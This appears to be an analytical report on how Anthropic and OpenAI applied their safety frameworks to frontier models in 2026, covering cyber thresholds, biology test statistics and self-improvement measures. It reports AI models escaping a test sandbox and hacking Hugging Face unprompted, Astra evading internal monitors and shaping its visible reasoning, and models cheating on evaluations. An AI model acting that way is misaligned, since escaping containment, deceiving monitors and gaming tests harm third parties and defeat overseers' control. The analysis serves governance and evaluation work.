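The opposite conclusion is that Anthropic protected the public through a choice it could have made differently. If a competitor had released an equally capable model in March, Anthropic might have decided that holding back its own would achieve little, and could have put it on general sale without breaking the policy. Another company with the same policy and test results could have done so even without a competitor's release.

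Discretion also gave Anthropic a great deal of power over other organisations. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. The policy contained no threshold or safeguard standard that a rejected hospital or software company could appeal to.

Discretion is easiest to justify when a danger is new, but Anthropic had already described both this ability and a possible response in 2025. It could have written a short rule prohibiting general release of any model with that ability until the model's cyber safeguards passed a stated test. Such a rule would have required what Anthropic did in April, while leaving it free to choose its partners and act on unforeseen dangers. The rule would also have had to define the test, which became important as soon as Anthropic considered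 a wider release.

### How access widened

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to use the model, provided they met its security requirements. Many were in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders therefore had limited time, and restricting access would protect the public less once attackers could get the same ability elsewhere.

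In late May, Anthropic said that models of this class "require stronger cyber safeguards before they can be generally released" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). On 2 June, it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built such safeguards yet.

A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and kept a less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, for selected users. A company executive told Axios that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5's safeguards might block some legitimate security work. The policy didn't specify how strong the safeguards for such a release had to be, so Anthropic set its own standard.

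Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days because of a jailbreak of its safeguards and restored it on 1 July, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic then proposed a five-level scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is.

Under that scale, a jailbreak is severe only if it gives attackers something that isn't already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources they need. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example, a software flaw called Log4Shell. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a lot, but one that finds it now gives them nothing new, because ordinary scanners can find it too.

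Anthropic took a different approach to biology, where it compared its models with the resources available in 2023. A moving comparison makes sense for software, because people can repair a flaw once they know about it. But it also means the same behaviour will count as less serious once competitors' models are capable of it, even if nobody has repaired the software.

In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5's skills available to more defenders through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* also reports a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. One of the fund's priorities is patching flaws in widely used projects, because the model had been finding flaws faster than people could check and repair them.

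Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on their work. Anthropic is moving the original partners into a level called Specialized Access. Its voluntary approach to cybersecurity now has tiers, but they classify customers by the access they need. The Responsible Scaling Policy still doesn't define how much hacking skill would make a model too dangerous for general release.

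## GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity: from "cannot rule out" to the top tier

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold for the most dangerous level of hacking skill, which it called Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's framework still did not describe the safeguards that a Critical model needs.

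### The wording of the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

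OpenAI doesn't precisely define the words that would decide a close case, and it gives no number for "many". The risk it lists beside the threshold is that someone could exploit "all software", which suggests a large number, but a committee could also decide that five systems count as "many".

A fully updated phone, a well-run company network and a military system with no internet connection are all "hardened", but to different degrees. The High threshold covers attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so OpenAI presumably means tougher targets at the Critical threshold, but it gives no examples.

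OpenAI's examples of "novel" attacks include those that use new zero-days or new ways of controlling machines after a break-in. By that standard, a routine network attack would be novel if it relied on one unknown flaw. If OpenAI instead meant a kind of attack that nobody had seen before, most professional hackers wouldn't meet the standard either.

The strictest reading of all these words might require a model to be able to break into almost anything before it counted as Critical, while the loosest might mean that OpenAI already had a Critical model in July.

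### Whether earlier models were already Critical

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them solve the tests. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released.

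OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Four days later, Nolan reported that several critics thought the models had met the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the research model had done so. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported that conclusion. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

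Johnson also saw room for dispute, because the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in July may not have been severe enough. A stricter reader might want to see a model take control of an operating system's core.

That doubt concerns only the first condition. The second has no severity requirement and fits the July attack better. The models had only a test to solve, and over several days they devised and carried out an attack that used previously unknown flaws. The critics' case is weakest on whether the targets were hardened, because the models got part of the way with login credentials that people had left exposed online.

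OpenAI could also have objected that the threshold describes "a model", whereas many copies had worked together in July. But it later counted a test in which Astra had up to 64 helper agents as evidence of Astra's own ability.

OpenAI has only partly answered the critics. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not rated the research model Critical. OpenAI didn't explain why in either announcement. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development "irrespective of deployment plans". If the critics were right about the research model, OpenAI's duty to halt would have begun before anyone announced any doubt about Astra.

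Outside reviewers were not well placed to settle the matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. In its own report, OpenAI traces related behaviour back to May.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's public case for rating Astra as Critical describes what the model did. It doesn't rest on a score passing an indicative threshold.

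OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even on its lowest reasoning setting. This was the least useful of its scores, though the most striking. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the fix, and has to build a working attack that uses the flaw. OpenAI thought some of these flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Even without this problem, a score of 100% would not have met the first condition, which is about flaws that nobody has reported yet.

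OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two new flaws and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are directly relevant to the threshold, although Astra began each task with a known flaw.

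The best evidence came from two long exercises on a real browser and a real operating system, which OpenAI did not name. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They could monitor the work for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer it.

Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, which OpenAI had set up in a hardened configuration, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control in less than 12 hours. Johnson had thought a strict reader might demand an attack like this one, on the core of the system.

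These exercises met most of the first condition, since the flaws were new, the targets were widely used and well protected, and nobody helped the model. But they covered only two systems, which is weak evidence for the "many" in the condition.

OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is also easier to satisfy than the threshold itself. On 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as able to exploit "many well-protected systems" without a person "guiding each step". This description leaves out the severity requirement and the word "critical", and it might allow some human involvement. If OpenAI applied this looser version, it erred on the side of caution.

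### What outside testers found

Irregular, the security lab that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reached a more reserved conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. It did successfully attack a browser's code engine, but the test had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the attack was less complete than the one OpenAI described.

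Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra lacked the ability. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were also only a rough guide, since both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the challenges it rated hard than on those it rated medium.

In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a stronger result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that was better defended than the institute's earlier ones. The network's designers had not planted any way in, so a model had to find its own. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a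 later model, succeeded in all 12.

The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The institute still thought the result supported the Critical rating for both models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

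| Tester and task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breaking software of the kind its internal systems use | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| OpenAI: working out what programs do without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Irregular: attacking current software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: the seven challenges in the top category | None | None |
| Irregular: long attacks with several stages | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
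| AI Security Institute: a well-protected company network | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |

These results are compatible if "hardened" is a matter of degree. Astra could break into some well-protected systems given enough time, but nobody showed it breaking into the best-protected ones. Test conditions probably explain part of the gap between OpenAI's and Irregular's results. OpenAI's experts let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours with web access and dozens of helpers, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. A success under generous conditions is better evidence of ability than a failure under tighter ones, as long as an attacker could arrange the generous conditions.

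OpenAI's exercises support the first condition of the Critical threshold, though the evidence for "many" is still weak. The British test supports the second, because the models found their own route and completed the attack. Since either condition is enough, the case for Critical was stronger in December than when OpenAI made its decision.

The British result also supports part of OpenAI's position in the July dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the network, which fits its High rating. The comparison did not include the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

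### What OpenAI did while it was unsure

OpenAI was publicly unsure for 25 days whether Astra presented a Critical risk, and this uncertainty was easy to mistake for a finding. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but at that point the company had claimed only preliminary evidence that it might.

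On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, which called for isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. Eleven days later, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which before July had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest. After the incident, it began to monitor all tests and reinforcement learning that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.) From 7 August, the monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

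Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if the most serious kind of alarm goes off and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI had not decided in advance what to do when it was unclear which tier a model belonged in.

OpenAI's best-known measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, is harder to attribute to the doubt about Astra. In its September account, OpenAI said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to give it time to secure its training systems. In August it had cited both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune described the pause as the first time OpenAI had interrupted development over safety concerns.

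OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

### "Halt further development"

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI stopped only some of the work on Astra, slowed some and let the rest continue.

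Some of OpenAI's actions in August followed its framework closely. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and OpenAI added them within a day of concluding that it could not rule out that level.

The text does not say whether the duty to halt applies when a developer is unsure whether a model is Critical. By the time OpenAI found that Astra was Critical, it had also judged its safeguards good enough for release, so by its own account it never had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the finding to achieve this. But a company that decides when to make a finding can wait until its safeguards are good enough that it would not have to halt.

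OpenAI has a reasonable defence. If "development" includes testing, a complete halt would have stopped the experiments that resolved the doubt and the training that made Astra safer. In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The framework also requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" Critical safeguards, even if they are not yet in place. OpenAI might argue that its August security rules specified them.

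That argument depends on a loose reading of the text. A standard would state how well safeguards have to work, but the August announcement only listed measures. In the framework, OpenAI describes security controls and tests of safeguards only for High models. It released Astra without the update it had expected to make first.

The missing standard makes the release hard to judge from outside. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what rate should have been high enough. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow. Astra completed 92% of requests to build a demonstration exploit with that special access and 2.4% without it.

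When OpenAI's testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company thought Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. With a Critical standard, OpenAI could have settled in advance whether a model with that ability was fit for release. Instead, its leadership decided on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group and with an internal report that the public can read only in summary.

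Anthropic had avoided a similar problem with Claude Opus 4 by ruling out ASL-4, whose weapons safeguards were also unwritten. OpenAI could not rule out Critical, its top tier. It could have begun writing the Critical standard in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, six months before the doubt about Astra arose.

OpenAI could also have written a rule for a model that might be Critical. Testing and safety work would continue in isolated systems, but training meant to make the model or its successors more capable would wait until OpenAI had either ruled out that the model had reached the threshold or published its standard. Under this rule, the large training run could not have restarted on 28 August.

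## GPT-6 Astra in biology: tests that disagree and scores close to the line

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons in the same system card. The evidence for the High rating was less consistent. OpenAI ran four tests for that level, and Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three and below it on one.

OpenAI says in one passage that it has "determined" that Astra reaches High, but in another that it is treating Astra as High only as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It took the same precaution in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, when it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

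### The four tests for the High level

OpenAI thinks novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing experiments and rarely write down. All four tests cover tacit knowledge in some form, mostly through descriptions of experiments that went wrong.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied the largest test, a set of virology questions. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. In ProtocolQA, a model must explain in a short written answer how to fix a glaring error added to a well-known published procedure. The tacit-knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about things that people usually learn only by trying a procedure or knowing someone who has. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures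 that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then added realistic and sometimes subtle mistakes.

| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Cut-off | Experts behind the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | 36 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | 19 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | Not stated |
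| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | 12 |

Human experts found ProtocolQA easier than TroubleshootingBench, as one would expect given its familiar procedures and obvious errors, but Astra did worse on ProtocolQA. OpenAI doesn't explain this difference.

### Counting refusals as right answers

The raw score counts only correct answers. OpenAI compares the refusal-adjusted score with the cut-off because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly for a user who gets around the refusal.

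On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra scores above the cut-off depends on how its refusals and evasive answers are counted. It answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, a raw score of 63.33%. It refused or evaded another 16, and counting those as correct raises the score to 54 of 60, or 90%. The raw score is 10 questions below the cut-off, and the adjusted score is six above it.

To reach 80%, Astra would have needed correct answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Random guessing among the four options would have got about four of them right. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it attempted, or 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16 right. But the refused questions may have been harder than the rest, since a model trained to withhold dangerous details will tend to refuse the most specialised questions.

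SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on a later model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If the refused questions earned no credit in OpenAI's raw scores, excluding them would give GPT-6 Astra 60% on virology, 43% on ProtocolQA, 86% on tacit knowledge and 57% on TroubleshootingBench. Each score is on the same side of its cut-off as OpenAI's adjusted score.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but the scores become less informative as models refuse more. A model that refused everything would score 100%, whatever it knew. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. (xAI's pass mark has the opposite weakness, because refusals lower the score.) Refusal rates can also change quickly. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its external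 filters off, an early variant refused 2.1% of the requests in one test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this uncertainty by running the same 60 questions on the "helpful-only" version of Astra, which was not trained to refuse and which OpenAI used in the tests for the Critical level. That would have produced a single score instead of a range from 63% to 90%.

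Other testers face a similar choice when models cheat. METR estimated the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in 50% of attempts. Research & Development World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

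### What luck can do to a score

A test is a sample of all the questions its writers could have asked. Astra would score slightly differently on another 108 questions like those in ProtocolQA, because the new set would by chance contain a few more or fewer that it could answer. Its true rate is the share it would get right on an endless supply of such questions.

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 4.8 percentage points for a score of 45.37% on 108 questions. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval, a range built by a method that contains the true rate 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so it includes the 54% cut-off.

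Astra's true rate is probably below the 54% cut-off, but the test does not firmly establish this. A model with a true rate of exactly 54% would score as low as Astra's 45.37% about 4% of the time.

The tacit-knowledge result, 54 of 60, is also close to its cut-off of 80%, but on the other side. The simple formula works badly near 100%, so statisticians prefer one called the Wilson interval. It gives a range of about 80% to 95%, with the lower end at the cut-off. Even this range is too generous, because the formula treats the 16 refusals as observed correct answers.

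On the other two tests, the scores are too far above the cut-offs for luck to matter much. The interval for virology is roughly 58% to 68%, against a cut-off of 31%, and the interval for TroubleshootingBench is 56% to 71%, against a cut-off of 36.4%.

These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample and that the results on them are independent. The second assumption does not hold for TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions on each of 52 procedures, because a model that misunderstands a procedure may fail all three. If Astra always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have 52 questions, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 75%, which is still well above the cut-off.

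The ProtocolQA interval may be slightly too wide. Astra's raw score of 41.36% is not a whole number of questions out of 108, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts at each question, which reduces the effect of chance. A modestly narrower interval would leave 54% just outside it.

A short test can easily put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 80% and a model's true rate of correct answers on tacit-knowledge questions is 75%. On a 60-question test, it would still reach the cut-off (48 correct answers) about 23% of the time. A model with a true rate of 85% would fall short about 11% of the time. With 240 questions, the weaker model would reach 80% only about 4% of the time.

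Three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had such a case with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Sol scored 79.2% on the tacit-knowledge test, less than one question short of the cut-off. That result does not distinguish Sol from a model that scored 81%.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for how developers report chemical and biological tests, including how the results inform decisions. OpenAI gives 95% intervals in its table of jailbreak results but reports Astra's biology scores as single numbers, even though those are the scores it compares with a cut-off. It publishes enough detail about the tests for outsiders to work out the missing intervals.

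### How firm the cut-offs are

On three of the tests, OpenAI set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of expert performance, the score that four in five experts fail to beat. It estimated that score from small groups of experts, so the cut-offs have sampling error too.

TroubleshootingBench had 12 experts. If they were a random draw from everyone with the relevant training, there is about a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all 12 were below the true 80th percentile, in which case even the best score in the group would be too low a cut-off. The range from the sixth-best score to the best would contain the true 80th percentile only about 91% of the time. Astra beat the benchmark's cut-off by 27 points, so a moderate error in it would not change the result.

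The uncertainty matters more for ProtocolQA, where Astra missed the cut-off by less than nine points. OpenAI has not published the 19 experts' individual scores, but if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 80th percentile has a standard error of about five points, similar to that of Astra's own score. With both errors combined, Astra's score could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points below the true 80th percentile to five above it.

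The tacit-knowledge cut-off, unlike the others, is a group score. OpenAI got 80% by marking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group usually does better than most of its members, so this cut-off is probably stricter than the others. How much stricter depends partly on the size of the group, which OpenAI does not give.

A developer also chooses which experts a model is compared with. SecureBio's virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology questions, and Anthropic used that average as its cut-off for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI used 31%, rounded up from the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile. A model that scored 26% would be above Anthropic's cut-off but below OpenAI's, though Astra scored far above both.

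None of these figures shows how good a model has to be before it helps a novice. Testing more experts would make the estimate of the 80th percentile more precise, but it would not make that percentile a better indicator of danger.

### Errors that more questions don't fix

Luck raises scores as often as it lowers them, and its effect shrinks as a test gets longer. A systematic error shifts every result in the same direction, so a longer test makes the score more precise without removing the error.

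Weak elicitation makes scores too low, and removing refusals doesn't always prevent this. On one of the tests for the Critical level, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is sensible when the aim is to find out how much a model can do.

Leaked answers usually raise scores, so they can't explain why the tests disagree. Astra did worst on ProtocolQA, the test it was most likely to have seen in training because it is based on a public set of questions. The tacit-knowledge questions have never been published. SecureBio checked for a related problem with a second version of its virology test, designed to resist shortcuts. Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, which is good evidence that tricks for eliminating wrong answers didn't inflate its score.

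A leak can also come from the test's own software. In a test OpenAI has now retired, a model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't told this. Some interim versions of the model worked it out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the phrase "single_true". A model that knew there was only one could score about 20% by guessing, and the cut-off was 30%. Astra scored zero, probably more because of how the test was set up than because of what Astra knew about proteins.

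A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test could be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be getting close, and it is considering retiring both. Two of Astra's three results above the cut-offs came from these tests. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still included TroubleshootingBench.

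Changes in how testers run a test can also look like changes in a model. SecureBio tests how well AI agents reproduce published biological software. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the version without safeguards reached 85% of the published performance. In Astra's card, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% and Astra 83%. The second comparison used six tasks that both models had attempted and may have used a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra's 83% with the older 85% would make Astra look slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

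Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would with a real user.

### Combining the four results

OpenAI did not publish a rule for combining the four results into one rating. The obvious rules give different ratings, and some of those ratings change depending on how refusals are treated or which tests are used.

| Rule for rating a model High | Astra, refusals counted as right | Astra, raw scores | Astra, without the two tests OpenAI may retire | GPT-6 Sol |
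|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test above its cut-off | High | High | High | High |
| More than half above | High | Not High | Not High | Not High |
| All above | Not High | Not High | Not High | Not High |
| Weighted, virology counts most | High | High | High | High |
| Weighted, ProtocolQA counts most | Not High | Not High | Not High | Not High |

In the weighted rows, the favoured test has a weight of 2, the other test that OpenAI is keeping has a weight of 1, and the two tests near saturation have a weight of 0.5 each. A model is rated High if the tests it passes carry more than half the total weight. A committee could defend favouring the virology test because it is the longest and deals with viruses directly, or ProtocolQA because it requires written answers and shows no sign of saturation. If the committee chooses the weights after seeing the scores, it is in effect choosing the rating.

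OpenAI rated both models High. GPT-6 Sol scored above the cut-off on only two of the four tests, so the company was not following a majority rule. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, did the same and was also rated High. The "any" rule is the only simple one in the table that fits all three decisions, though OpenAI also considered other evidence, such as earlier laboratory studies and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the models.

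When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity capabilities in February, it used nearly the opposite rule, regarding a pass on all three of its tests as necessary for High. Under that rule, the ProtocolQA score alone would have kept Astra below High in biology.

The rules lead to different mistakes. Suppose a harmless model has a 10% chance of beating each cut-off by luck, and a dangerous one has an 80% chance of beating each. If one result above a cut-off is enough for High, the developer will catch the dangerous model almost every time but will also flag the harmless one 34% of the time. Requiring at least three of the four results to be above their cut-offs reduces false alarms to less than 1% but misses the dangerous model 18% of the time. Requiring all four misses it 59% of the time. These figures assume that errors on the four tests are independent. Since all four measure laboratory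 troubleshooting, their errors are probably correlated, which would make the rules' error rates more similar.

Astra's failure on ProtocolQA doesn't rule out an ability to help novices, although a single clear failure on an essential skill can rule out an ability whatever the other scores. The test's cut-off is set at the level of a strong expert, and a novice could benefit from much less. The failure is also the least certain of the four results, because Astra's score is only 1.8 standard errors from the cut-off, compared with 2.6 for tacit knowledge and far more for the other two.

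OpenAI could write a rule that fits both the evidence and what it did, by treating a model as High unless its whole interval is below the cut-off on every test. This margin would be much like the guard bands that calibration laboratories use. Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would all be High under this rule. OpenAI would no longer have to decide whether 79.2% counts as 80%, and it would have a reason to write longer tests, because they give narrower intervals.

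### The tests for the Critical level

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineer one from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

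| What the model has to predict | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will assemble | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| How well proteins from bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 11.35 | 9.40 |

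The first test shows how much a larger sample helps. A model ranks 1,100 virus variants, and its score measures how closely its ranking matches the laboratory's, where 1 is a perfect match. If the variants are independent, the 95% interval for Astra is about 0.48 to 0.57. The whole interval is below the cut-off, unlike the interval for ProtocolQA.

The cut-offs are much less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls all four preliminary and says the newer three were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the mutation test. Experts answered the same questions as the model in the High tests, but here they estimated what score would be worrying on a proxy for a dangerous task. Astra's 0.45 on the coronavirus test is reassuring if the 0.75 cut-off is about right, but much less so if the worrying level is 0.50.

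All four tests also concern design. OpenAI lists other obstacles that an expert might need help with, including coming up with ideas, laboratory work and automation, so a model that is poor at design could still help an expert who is good at it. SecureBio had concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it found important limits in the model's judgement. OpenAI widened its testing in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out simulated laboratory work, invent new computational methods and predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The prediction test uses 21 unpublished results. If OpenAI marked each prediction right or wrong, the score could easily be off by 20 percentage points through luck alone.

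### Forty-one bugs and an unpublished cut-off

OpenAI found that Astra did not reach High in AI self-improvement. It ran five tests of skills such as writing efficient code for OpenAI's own chips and training small models. It introduced this set with GPT-5.6 Sol because one older test was becoming saturated and another contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

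OpenAI compares only one of Astra's five results with an indicative threshold. That test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, because it involves a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 out of 41. OpenAI says this is below the threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold.

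With only 41 bugs, the 95% interval for Astra's true fix rate runs from about 63% to 88%. The cut-off must be above Astra's score of 78.05%, but if it is anywhere up to 88%, the score does not show that the true rate is below it. If the cut-off is 80%, Astra would have passed by fixing one more bug.

This borderline result had larger consequences than the ones in biology. Astra had the High safeguards for biology however the tests were read, but a High rating in self-improvement would have given OpenAI a reason to add new ones. On 17 November, about 11 weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Without the cut-off, outsiders could not have known in September how many bugs short of that rating Astra was.

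## Anthropic's research-speed threshold: measured just under the line, then declared met

OpenAI judges whether AI is taking over AI research by testing individual models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which tried to fix 41 bugs. Anthropic also looks at how fast its models improve from one to the next. A company can therefore meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research even if none of its models does so alone.

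On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met its research-speed threshold. A day later, it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold.

### What counts as double the speed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. The replacement condition holds if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The speed condition holds if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

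The speed condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the progress it would have expected without much help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, which excludes a one-off gain such as one from a large round of hiring.

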